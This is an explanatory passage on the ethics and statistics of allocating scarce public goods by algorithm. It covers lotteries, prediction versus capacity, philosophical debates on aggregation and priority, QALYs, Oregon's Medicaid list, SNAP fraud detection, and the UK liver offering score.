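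The other dataset comes from a US cancer registry. Moon and colleagues trained a model, without using race, to predict which of 135,482 breast cancer patients would die of the disease within five years. At the same 5 per cent cut-off, the model selected 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of White patients. In both datasets, the ratio between the groups' selection rates rose as places became scarcer and fell when the researchers added random noise to the scores to imitate a less accurate model.

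The researchers calculated the scores and set the cut-offs themselves, so neither dataset shows how an agency allocated resources. The Toronto result at the tightest cut-off is based on about 29 families. Adding the same random noise to everyone's score also imitates real errors poorly, because real errors tend to be larger for people with sparse records. Moon and colleagues expect such uneven errors to widen the gap further.

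### When a larger ratio is the intended result

Moon and colleagues call imprecision an "unintentional equity buffer", because random errors give people in the lower-scoring group a chance they would otherwise lose. Their cancer data show why this is not a general argument for less accurate rankings. Within five years, 10.7 per cent of the Black patients and 5.5 per cent of the White patients had died of breast cancer. That ratio, almost 2, is practically the same as the ratio of the two groups' selection rates at the model's tightest cut-off. A noisier model would have brought the selection rates closer together by moving places from Black patients to White patients, who were about half as likely to die of the disease.

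The housing example has the same structure. With 20 homes, a high-risk applicant has a 50 per cent chance of getting one whether she belongs to X or Y. If the categories are accurate, the ratio of 3 arises only because more members of X are at high risk, and the allocation carries out the policy of a council that voted to house high-risk people first.

But suppose that Y has few members in the high-risk category because its members seldom see the doctors who record risk. The table would look the same, and the ratio of 3 would then be an injustice. A large ratio between groups is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. To do that, an auditor has to compare people from different groups who have the same score, as Obermeyer's team did.

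The Toronto data are harder to interpret. A high score may mean that a family is in difficulty, or that its caseworker writes notes in a style the LLM scores as lack of progress. The family also may not benefit from a child welfare agency's attention. Moon and colleagues accept this uncertainty because their formula describes who gets selected, whether selection is a benefit or a burden.

If many programmes use the same ranking of need, even an accurate one, the people just below the cut-off for one programme will be just below the cut-off for the next, and may never receive anything.

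### Lotteries, queues and quotas

An agency can get different results from the same 20 homes by changing the rule. The alternatives below use the same 100 applicants. Under the group quota, X and Y each get 10 homes, and high-risk people come first within each group.

| Rule | Homes for high-risk people | X housed | Y housed | Chance for a high-risk person in X | Chance for a high-risk person in Y |
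|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category by category | 20 | 30% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed shares for categories (60:40) | 12 | 23% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Lottery among everyone | 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Quota for each group | 20 | 20% | 20% | 33% | 100% |

The lottery and the quota both close the gap between groups, but the lottery does it by giving 12 homes to low-risk people. The quota gives every home to high-risk people, but a high-risk member of X is then only a third as likely to get one as an equally high-risk member of Y. Because high risk is more common in X, no rule can give every home to high-risk people, give people at equal risk the same chance, and house the same share of each group.

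The table gives no fixed result for a queue because the result depends on who arrives first. If the order of arrival were unrelated to group or risk, the average results would match the lottery's. In practice, people with time, transport and good information tend to apply sooner.

In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center expected 450 courses of an antibody drug that helped protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) report in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* that a committee at the health system rejected both a queue and referral by doctors because it expected either to worsen existing disparities. State guidelines did not allow the committee to consider race directly. It entered all 10,834 patients in the highest-risk category into a lottery and gave those from disadvantaged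 neighbourhoods two entries.

Residents of those neighbourhoods made up 16.6 per cent of the lottery pool and 29.1 per cent of the winners. Black patients made up 7.1 per cent of the pool and 9.1 per cent of the winners. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, because many declined it and others did not answer repeated calls. Most of the lottery's effect on racial disparity disappeared between the offer and the injection, as only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners.

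A lottery can be limited to some candidates and weighted by their scores. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make a moral case for lotteries and measure how much they reduce accuracy. They used Swiss records to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, with places for a quarter of the jobseekers. When the places went to the people with the highest scores, about 63 per cent of the choices were correct. In a partial lottery, the top eighth of jobseekers had guaranteed places, and the next quarter entered a draw for the remaining half of the places, with better odds for higher scores. This reduced the share of correct choices by only 0.8 per cent, because scores near the cut-off do little to predict who will stay unemployed.

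Lotteries also help with repeated exclusion. In simulations with more than two organisations choosing from the same people, Jain and colleagues found that using lotteries, at a 2 per cent loss in expected benefit, cut the share of people rejected by every organisation by over 20 per cent. They do not consider human inconsistency an adequate substitute, because prejudice can concentrate officials' mistakes on the same groups. The same objection applies to relying on an inaccurate model, since an agency can decide who enters a lottery and with what odds but cannot control its errors in that way.

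Moon and colleagues suggest giving everyone in a band above a certain score equal priority and allocating places by a draw. The edge of the band then becomes a new cut-off. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) illustrates this with research grants. One proposal wins outright, and two others each have a 50 per cent chance of the last award. If a fourth proposal's score rises slightly, it enters the draw. Its chance jumps from zero to a third, and the other two proposals' chances fall to a third. The paper's remedy is to let the odds rise gradually with the score.

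### More places or better predictions

With 20 homes and 40 high-risk applicants, even a flawless ranking leaves half of them without a home. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asks when an agency should spend its next pound on more places and when on a better model. His *prediction-access ratio* divides the benefit of a small expansion in places by the benefit of a small improvement in prediction. In a simple statistical model,

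prediction-access ratio = γ / α,

where α is the share of people the programme can serve and γ² is the share of the variation in benefit that the model explains. If a model explains 4 per cent of the variation, γ is 0.2. With places for 5 per cent of people, the ratio is 4, so more places are the better investment unless they cost over four times as much as the equivalent step in prediction. The result assumes that the programme helps most people who receive it. It does not apply to something like an invasive medical test, where a good model is also useful for sparing people harm.

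*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict which of them, about 15 per cent, would be out of work for more than a year. The model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of such predictions. Screening the top quarter of its ranking would find 56 per cent of the people at risk, and finding three quarters of them would mean screening about 40 per cent of all jobseekers. Starting from that level of accuracy, screening another 10 per cent of all jobseekers generally found more of the people at risk than improving the model to explain another 10 percentage points of the variation, as long as the agency could screen no more people than were at risk.

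Better prediction was most valuable when the model was close to useless or close to perfect. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper identified only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. An agency could make up that difference by screening slightly more people, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to a jobseeker.

A healthcare simulation in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a rule based on patients' expected benefit with one that served anyone above a risk threshold. The advantage of the benefit rule grew as capacity tightened, which shows that a good rule matters more under scarcity. Because both rules had the same number of places, the comparison doesn't show that improving the rule does more good than adding places.

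The choice between places and predictions also depends on what the programme is trying to maximise. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated cash grants in Ethiopia using survey data on 4,694 households. Each grant was worth $100, and surveying a household to measure its poverty cost about $13, both adjusted for local prices. When the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a typical programme that surveyed 20 per cent of households and paid 5 per cent was already well balanced, and a larger budget should have expanded both surveys and grants.

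They then changed the objective so that a dollar counts for more the poorer the household is. The formula has the same form as alpha-fairness with α set to 3, so an extra dollar counts eight times as much for a household with half the consumption. Reaching the very poorest now mattered far more than reaching households just below the line. By this measure, the same programme was spending too little on surveys and should use much of its initial budget to find out who is poor before expanding its grants.

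## Moral and cultural objections to efficient outcomes

People can object that an allocation is wrong even when the agency makes accurate predictions and spends its whole budget where the money adds most to the objective function. Their objection can concern three different faults, each of which needs a different remedy.

The software may use a bad proxy, as the hospital software did when it used spending as a measure of illness. A better target variable resolves this objection without any loss of efficiency.

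The designers may have left out a legitimate aim, as Das shows with an example from organ transplants. Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first, although transplanting people earlier might produce better results overall. Passing over the sickest would leave everyone feeling that society could abandon them. That fear is itself a harm, so a planner who wants to maximize total welfare has a reason to count it.

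In the last case, the software optimises a complete and well-measured objective, and people still reject the outcome. This is the only case in which efficiency and ethics really conflict. Suppose a severely ill woman applies to the boiler scheme. Helping her would cost £30,000, because her house needs £27,000 of other work before anyone can install a boiler. The council could spend the same money on boilers for ten households with mild coughs. She would gain 50 points on a health scale, and the ten would gain 8 each, or 80 in total. Her neighbours accept every figure and still think the council should help her first.

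The neighbours' view could be added to the formula as another aim, such as extra weight for severe illness, as many moral views can. But the extra weight adds no health overall. The software would choose an option worth 50 points over one worth 80, and someone would still have to defend that choice to the ten households.

### Adding up benefits across people

Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce. The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this treats a society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person gets the pain and the relief. In the home-care example, when A got all 12 hours, A gained 27 units and B lost 9, so nobody experiences the net gain of 18. Philosophers call Rawls's objection the objection from the *separateness of persons*.

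If the objection were a ban on making anyone worse off for the sake of others, it would rule out almost every public budget. Rawls did not interpret it that way, and his theory permits inequalities that benefit the worst-off. So the objection shows that a larger total benefit is not a sufficient justification, but deciding which losses are acceptable requires a further principle.

Departing from the maximum also harms people. Suppose the boiler council reserves some boilers for the cases its members found most moving, and the scheme then prevents 30 hospital admissions instead of 40. Ten more people go to hospital that winter, and nobody will know which ten, because each refused household only had a somewhat higher chance of an admission. Unlike the woman with the expensive house, they cannot take their case to a newspaper, but they are separate persons as much as she is. Anyone who departs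 from the maximum owes them a better reason than the fact that nobody can identify them.

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that a larger number of victims is in itself a reason to help them. He imagined having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. If David owned the drug, Taurek argued, he could keep it without wronging anyone. David could respond to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking "Worse for whom?", since none of the six stands to lose more than one life. Taurek wrote that many people's minor headaches likewise do not add up to anyone's migraine. If he had no special reason to favour either side, he would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance.

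Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, holds that the number of people on each side is always relevant and can sometimes be decisive. He points out that Taurek's advice would be the same even with one person on one side and ten billion on the other.

Taurek also infers what an outsider may do from what David may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, tests this inference with a case in which an outsider can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm might be permitted to save it rather than the other stranger's life. If the outsider's duties had to match the owner's, the outsider would have no duty to save the life either. An obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the owner, unlike the outsider, has a special permission to protect his own body.

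Public officials are outsiders in this sense, and they do not own the goods they hand out. Taurek accepted that an army doctor could not give the army's last doses to a foreign friend while five soldiers died. His coin toss could still apply where all six people have an equal claim on a public supply, so the point about ownership does not refute his view.

*Don't Count on Taurek* (Cohen, 2014) gives a different reply, arguing that ignoring numbers makes choices inconsistent. For example, an agency might be able to save Ann alone, Ben alone, or both Ben and Carl. If it ignores numbers, it tosses a coin between Ann and Ben, and also between Ann and the pair. Yet it should plainly save the pair rather than Ben alone. If the coin tosses mean that the options are equally good, these judgments contradict each other. Taurek could answer that he never meant to rank outcomes. That answer works for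 a person, but not for software that sorts options by a score, because the score ranks them.

Thomas Scanlon looked for a position between Taurek's and the utilitarian one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he judged principles by the objections that individuals could raise on their own behalf. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon held that it must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

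When the choice is between one death and five, though, Scanlon thought that we should save the five. The one person's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the other four break the tie. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines this argument, a version of which she also defended, and Michael Otsuka's criticism of it. Otsuka worried that the other four break the tie only in combination with the person whose claim has already been balanced, so the argument still relies on the adding up it was meant to avoid.

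Comparing individual complaints can also leave an agency with a circular ranking, in which each plan loses to another. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) gives two plans for three people, and adding a third plan completes the circle.

| Plan | Tom | Dick | Harriet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An impartial observer would probably call the plans equally good, because each gives out the same three amounts. But if the agency always avoids the largest individual loss, it prefers B to A, because Tom would lose 2 under A while Dick and Harriet would each lose only 1 under B. By the same reasoning, it prefers C to B and A to C. Someone who shares Scanlon's view of Jones could keep it as a constraint, under which small benefits never outweigh a severe harm, and add up only claims of similar seriousness. The agency then has to decide which claims count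 as similar, and cases on either side of that line will look much alike.

### Priority to the worse off

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts from a case by Thomas Nagel in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child more than moving to the city would help the disabled child. Nagel thought the disabled child's needs were more urgent, even though the benefit was smaller.

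Parfit distinguished two reasons for agreeing. An egalitarian thinks it is bad that one child is worse off *than the other*. On what he called the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how well off anyone else is. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them.

Egalitarianism and the Priority View differ when the only way to reach equality is to take something from the better-off without helping anybody. The Priority View gives no reason to level down in this way, but an egalitarian thinks doing so is good in one respect. Parfit cites the philosopher Larry Temkin, who accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, although he would not blind anybody.

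Prioritarianism can also be written as an objective function. Parfit held that welfare has diminishing moral importance, and alpha-fairness expresses the same idea when α is above zero, provided that u measures how well off people end up and not just what the programme gave them. Neither specifies how much priority the worse off should get. Prioritarianism is less demanding than maximin because a large enough benefit to someone better off can outweigh a smaller benefit to someone worse off.

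Officials would still have to decide who counts as worse off. Parfit imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness among the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. Everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that amount of relief. The rich patients have the more urgent need, but the poor have worse lives overall. A benefits office that goes by lifetime income and a hospital that goes by current pain could both claim to put the worst-off first.

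Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a deeper objection to the Priority View in 2009. Suppose one person will soon develop either a slight or a severe impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment helps only with the slight impairment and the other only with the severe one. If the expected benefits are equal, she may reasonably have no preference. The Priority View favours the treatment for the severe impairment, even if its expected benefit is somewhat lower, although nobody else is involved who could be worse off than she is. A defender can limit the view to conflicts between people, but then comparisons between people, which Parfit wanted to avoid, seem to matter.

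### Fairness and the case for a draw

In his paper *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguished claims from other reasons for giving somebody a good. A claim is something owed to that person. A patient's brilliance as a surgeon may be a reason to save her, but it does not strengthen her claim to the medicine. Broome held that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to an indivisible good, a lottery at least gives each an equal chance of receiving it. A lottery can therefore be right even when one candidate would benefit slightly more than the others.

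Broome allowed that other considerations can outweigh fairness. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* reaches a similar position on rescues. With 1,000,000 people on one side and 1,000,001 on the other, tossing a coin may be better than choosing the larger group, because it shows equal respect and saves only half a life fewer on average. With one person against five, a toss saves three people on average instead of five, and two more expected deaths are a lot to accept for the same gesture of respect.

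A supporter of saving the five can also appeal to equal chances. If the six had to choose a rule before knowing who would need the whole dose, each would have a five-in-six chance of survival under "save the five" and an even chance under the coin toss, so all of them would choose to save the five. This argument is good for illnesses that could strike anyone, but much weaker for someone who has belonged to the losing group since birth.

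### Quality-adjusted life years and disability

Health economists often measure benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). They multiply each year of life by a rating of its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Suppose two people need the same life-saving operation, and each would live another 20 years with it. One is in full health apart from the emergency. The other is paralysed from the waist down, a condition rated 0.7. Saving the first adds 20 QALYs and saving the second adds 14, so an agency that maximises QALYs puts the paralysed patient second.

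The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987. The paralysed person has already had one misfortune, and under the formula that misfortune becomes a reason to impose another. She may value her remaining years as much as anyone does, and in Broome's terms her claim to stay alive is equally strong.

Part of the problem may be that the 0.7 rating is too low. Such ratings often come from members of the public who imagine a disability, while people who have lived with one for years tend to rate their own lives higher. But better surveys would not remove the whole objection, because an agency that ranks by QALYs will put the patient second whenever her true rating is even slightly below 1.

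The best defence of the rating is that disabled people need it too. Suppose a new treatment would let the paralysed patient walk. If her current health is rated 0.7, the treatment would gain her 6 QALYs over 20 years. If the agency rates it at 1 to protect her in the queue for surgery, the treatment would gain her none. The agency could instead count every year of added life as 1 and use ratings only for treatments that improve life. But then a drug that extends life while leaving patients bedridden would score the same as one that gives them as many extra years in good health.

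Peter Singer and colleagues answered Harris in 1995 that self-interested people who did not know their own condition would choose to maximise QALYs. This is the same as the six patients' argument. A person born disabled can accept the arithmetic and reply that she never had a chance of being born without the disability. For life-saving treatment, the case for a rule against lowering someone's priority because of an unrelated disability therefore seems stronger than the case for maximising total QALYs. The rule would reduce that total, and the agency should publish by how much.

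### Oregon's list

In the late 1980s Oregon decided to cover more of its poor residents under Medicaid and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission paired conditions with treatments, such as pneumonia with antibiotics, and ranked the pairs by cost-effectiveness. The state would then fund treatments from the top down until the money ran out. The formula was

cost per unit of benefit = cost / (benefit × years it lasts),

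and a lower figure meant a higher place. Benefit was a number from 0 to 1, which the commission derived partly from a telephone survey of about a thousand residents.

The first list, in 1990, failed at once. Baron and Ubel report in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (2001) that it ranked surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy about the same as caps for damaged teeth. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb, which can kill the woman. David Hadorn, a doctor and health policy researcher, published the figures in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991.

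| | Cost | Benefit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 |

Capping a tooth and performing the operation each cost a little under $120 per unit of benefit, so they were ranked next to each other. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 105 teeth. By the state's own measure, those caps were worth 33.6 units of benefit and the operation 34.1. The commissioners found the ranking so counterintuitive that they never sent it to the legislature.

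Hadorn argued that cost-effectiveness conflicts with the *rule of rescue*, the conviction that we must save an identifiable person in mortal danger if we can. On this account, no number of capped teeth makes up for letting the woman die. Scanlon's transmitter room example has the same structure, but the small benefits come from watching football rather than from dentistry.

Others blamed poor data. The figure of 0.08 implies that having an uncapped tooth is 8 per cent as bad as death for as long as it stays uncapped, which is hard to believe. But people do give such answers. In a study that Baron and Ubel describe, people rated life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which caused mild pain about once a month, at 92 on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). By that rating, twelve or thirteen cysts would be as bad as one death. If the true benefit of a cap were a tenth of Oregon's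 figure, capping would cost about $1,190 per unit of benefit, and the operation would rank far above it.

An error in one price could explain the most notorious pair on the list. Correcting it would not fully answer Hadorn's objection, because about 1,050 caps would still equal one operation, and a believer in the rule of rescue would reject that exchange too. Asking people directly to compare numbers of lives saved with numbers of people cured might give better ratings. If someone would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of a condition, they value each cure at no more than a quarter of a life, even if they had rated the condition halfway between death and health.

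Baron and Ubel tested a third explanation, that people making a direct choice concentrate on the most prominent feature, which in medicine is how much the treatment helps each patient, and neglect the cost. Seventy volunteers rated 16 treatments on a website, both with and without information on cost. They then saw a ranking based on the ratings they had given with cost information, with the costs still shown, and could say which items seemed too high or too low. Forty-seven of them asked for changes, which on average favoured expensive, highly beneficial treatments. Poor data about costs could not explain this, since the volunteers were correcting their own judgments of the figures they had been shown.

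The effect was small. The average correlation between an item's cost and volunteers' wish to move it up was 0.11, and 23 volunteers made no changes. The experiment also doesn't show which judgment was mistaken. Someone who moves a liver transplant up the list may have forgotten how many other patients the money would treat, or may have remembered and decided that saving a life comes first.

Oregon's commissioners started again by sorting treatments into 17 categories and ranking them, with treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery near the top. They then moved individual items by hand. According to Hadorn, in *Oregon Priority-Setting Process*, the final method did not directly include cost, a clear departure from the theory behind the first list. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992 because it thought the survey ratings undervalued the lives of disabled people, in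 violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act. It approved a revised version in 1993.

The hand-sorting let people see and challenge the commissioners' value judgments, though it looks less methodical. Its weakness is that a treatment's cost still determines how many other patients go without care.

### Repugnance and taboo trade-offs

Some people object to the kind of exchange an allocation involves, regardless of how much anyone receives. The economist Alvin Roth, in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), called a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others want to stop them. Californians voted in 1998 to ban the sale of horse meat for human consumption, though many Europeans eat it. Lending at interest was once repugnant across Christian Europe and is now ordinary, while selling oneself into indentured service was once accepted and is now repugnant.

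Roth observed that adding money often makes an otherwise acceptable transaction repugnant. Giving a kidney to a stranger is admirable, but selling one is illegal almost everywhere. Das notes that Iran is an exception. Roth advised economists to treat repugnance as a real constraint, whether or not they share the feeling.

Kidney exchange, which Alvin Roth helped to design, works around the ban on selling kidneys. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and a second couple has the same problem. If each man's kidney suits the other's wife, both women can get a transplant without any money changing hands. Exchange recovers some of the efficiency lost to the ban, but it cannot help a patient who has no willing donor and is not reached by any chain of swaps.

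The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when someone weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who could save a boy called Johnny with a liver transplant costing a million dollars. In one version, the hospital could spend the money on equipment and salaries instead, which Tetlock called a *taboo trade-off*. In another, the administrator had to choose between Johnny and a second sick boy, which Tetlock called a *tragic trade-off*. The experimenters also varied which option the administrator chose and whether he found the decision easy or agonised over it.

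Participants thought better of an administrator who took his time deciding which of two boys to save, but worse of one who hesitated between saving Johnny and saving money, even if he chose Johnny in the end. Those who read about the second choice, a taboo trade-off, were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign afterwards, as if to cleanse themselves of it.

Participants reacted to the comparison itself as well as to the result. This is a problem for allocation systems, because an objective function that covers both lives and money has to make the comparison explicit. An official can make the same allocation without stating a price for a life, and so avoid the anger. Outrage at an explicit weight is therefore weak evidence that the weight is wrong, and an agency that gives in to the outrage may only make the weight implicit again.

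Whether people see a trade-off as taboo or tragic also depends on how much they are told about it. A hospital's million dollars might pay for equipment that would save other children. Oregon's commissioners would have been more accurate if they had described their choice as one between patients, though the tooth caps would still have been hard to justify to the public.

Still, discomfort with putting a price on some things may protect something that a cost-benefit analysis misses. If a hospital visibly prices its patients, they may trust it less, and fewer people may agree to donate organs. Researchers can measure these effects. People may also believe that some things should have no price, whatever the effects, and no experiment can refute that belief.

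### Shopping habits that looked like fraud

A cultural objection can also correct a factual error. The US food-stamp programme, now called SNAP, gives poor households money for groceries on a debit card. Shops are not allowed to exchange these benefits for cash, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) searches the card records for signs of this.

The Seattle Times' *USDA disqualifies three Somalian markets from accepting federal food stamps* (2002) reports that this search led the department to bar three groceries that sold halal meat to East African Muslims from the programme. Customers at one shop were spending several hundred dollars at a time, while the average purchase at that type of shop in Washington State was $13.83. Some totals were in whole dollars, and several households made large purchases within minutes of each other at the shop's only till.

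The owners had an explanation for each sign. Families shopped once a month, and several would arrive together in one car. They phoned ahead, so their orders were ready, and they ordered meat by price, such as fifty dollars' worth of goat, so the totals were round numbers. Mulligan and Bamberger add that a family might buy a whole goat to freeze and eat over several weeks.

The department denied targeting Somalis and said that its transaction records did not immediately show whom a shop served. That was part of the problem, because the same pattern means different things in different shops. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of all shops trade benefits for cash and 80 per cent of those show the suspicious pattern. Among honest shops, 2 per cent of ordinary groceries and 60 per cent of halal butchers show it too. Then

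chance that a flagged ordinary grocery is guilty = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.019) = 68%
chance that a flagged halal butcher is guilty = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.57) = 7%.

Later that year the department lifted the ban on two of the three grocers. Davila reported in *Public's questions leave bitter taste for Seattle's small Somalian community* that the department had concluded the shopping patterns reflected cultural practices. The patterns were therefore a bad proxy for fraud, and no one had to choose between catching fraud and respecting a culture.

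Similar explanations failed in a later case from Lewiston, Maine. In *Irobe v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Selya, 2018), a federal appeals court upheld a lifetime ban on a small Somali grocery. In four months the shop had processed 205 purchases of between $174 and $1,050, in a city where the average purchase was about $45. In 51 instances a household had spent at least 90 per cent of its monthly benefits there in under nine hours. The owner testified that customers bought costly goat and camel meat, and rice in bulk, and came in groups because few had transport. But the court held that a shop must prove its innocence, and he had documented none of the suspicious purchases.

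The court was right that a general remark about culture should not excuse just any transaction, since a dishonest grocer could make the same remark. It suggested that a shop could rebut a whole class of suspicions by showing that similar shops had equally large sales. Lewiston had several larger Somali markets that would have made a good comparison. But the department holds the records of every purchase at every shop, and a grocer can't look up a competitor's. The department could make that comparison before it sends a letter.

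Few accused shopkeepers get far enough to ask for it. The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program* (2018) reports that only 20 of 1,283 administrative reviews in 2017 reversed a ban. An analyst who had worked with the detection system for more than ten years testified that he did not know who had set its thresholds. The Department of Agriculture replied that its staff, not the software, decide whether to investigate and charge a shop. The department can also get more direct evidence from undercover investigations. The Gilmer Mirror's *USDA’s Operation SNAP Back Hits the Five Boroughs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 it announced action against 170 New York retailers after hundreds of these investigations.

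One of the barred shopkeepers in The Intercept's article, Porfirio Mejia, let regular customers in Manhattan buy food on credit and pay when their benefits arrived. The system flagged the large single payments that resulted. Mejia admits that he broke a rule against credit but says that he never traded benefits for cash. His case involves a conflict between a neighbourhood custom and a rule that makes fraud easier to detect. The department can reasonably keep the rule, but a lifetime ban for trafficking is harder to justify because it treats selling on credit as if it were trading benefits for cash.

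### When a cultural objection should bind

People's strong feelings don't show whether their objection should limit an allocation. Most white Americans once found interracial marriage repugnant. The support of respected local people doesn't settle the question either. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose who would receive scarce kidney dialysis in the 1960s. It relied heavily on candidates' supposed worth to society, giving much weight to their economic status, and so turned its members' own values into a medical priority.

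Officials can ask whether the objection rests on a claim they can check. The Seattle grocers said that families shopped once a month and ordered meat by price, which anyone could have checked. The agency should correct its model if such a claim is true and can dismiss the objection if it is false, without having to defer to a culture in either case.

When an objection doesn't rest on a factual mistake, it still matters whose life it governs. A patient who refuses a heart valve made from pig tissue is deciding about her own body, and offering her another valve takes little from anyone else. In 1998 the relatives of a patient in Sheffield, in the north of England, agreed to donate the patient's organs only if the recipients were white, and the health service accepted. Compared with losing the organs, this made some people better off and arguably nobody worse off, so it passes Pareto's test.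 A government inquiry nevertheless condemned the arrangement because a public service had agreed to sort patients by race. The relatives' demand concerned other people's status, and they would be unlikely to have accepted the same rule with the races reversed.

Refusing such an offer may lead to deaths, so the principle behind the refusal should be strong enough to justify them. The justification is that every patient has a claim to equal treatment by a service that belongs to all of them. No comparable claim supports a wish to keep another group away from a public good.

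Agencies should also look for a way to respect the objection that sacrifices less efficiency, as kidney exchange did, and let individuals decide whether to use it. Members of a community disagree, and a leader who asks for separate treatment on everyone's behalf may override those who want the standard service. An optional exemption avoids this problem, so a rule that binds the whole community needs a stronger justification.

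These questions don't settle whether kidney sales should be banned. The ban restricts what other people may do with their bodies and leaves some patients to die waiting, and both count against it. Its supporters can answer that they would accept the ban for themselves, rich or poor, and that it protects people whose poverty would push them to sell. Whether it does protect them is partly a factual question, and evidence from a regulated market could change minds. Someone who would keep the ban even if sellers and patients both did well under such a market is defending the idea that a body should have no price, and should be ready to say so to the patients on the waiting list.

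## A worked case: who gets a donor liver in the United Kingdom

Before 2018, a donor liver in the United Kingdom usually went first to the local transplant centre, whose doctors gave it to the sickest patient it suited. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. For many livers, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score now compares patients on the waiting lists of all seven centres, and each liver is offered to a named patient. Much of the dispute since then has been about the five-year period over which the formula counts survival.

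### Need, utility and benefit

The scheme's designers considered three goals. Under *need*, the liver goes to the patient who would die soonest without it. Under *utility*, it goes to the patient who would live longest after the operation, and under *benefit*, to the patient whose life it would extend the most. Three invented patients show how these goals can conflict. The figures are how many of the next five years each patient is expected to live.

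| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Ruth | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Imran | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Peter comes first if livers are allocated by need, Ruth if by utility and Imran if by benefit. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, sets out the arguments for each goal. Ranking by need is easy to understand and keeps deaths on the waiting list low, and most national schemes use it, but the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant. Ranking by utility gets the most life out of each liver, but more of the sickest patients die, and doctors find survival after a transplant hard to predict. Ranking by benefit is a compromise between the two and is the hardest to check.

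According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in November 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Statisticians built separate models of survival on the list and after a transplant, then simulated what would have happened under each goal in 2013, when there were 1,287 registrations and 629 donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for transplant staff, gives the results.

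| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Existing arrangements | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit gave the most patient-years and tied with ranking by need for the fewest deaths. But a national ranking by need alone would have delivered 606 of the 681 extra patient-years, and taking survival after the transplant into account added only the other 75.

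### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, the software estimates two survival curves for each eligible patient. One gives the chance of being alive at each point in time with this liver, and the other gives the chance without a transplant. The score is the area between them over five years:

score = ∫ (survival with transplant − survival without transplant) dt, from 0 to 5 years.

The area under a curve is the average time such a patient would live within the five years, so the score cannot exceed about 1,826 days.

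The score is based on the area, which is not quite the same as the difference in a patient's chances of being alive in five years, as simplified accounts often describe it. If one patient would die after a month without a transplant and another after four years, neither would be alive at five years, so their needs would be equal under the simplified measure. The first patient's need is much greater when measured by the area.

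The formula uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease and blood test results, and six about the donor. The software leaves out any patient whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, applies rules on blood groups, and sorts the rest by score. It breaks ties by registration number, but ties will almost never occur because it calculates scores to five decimal places.

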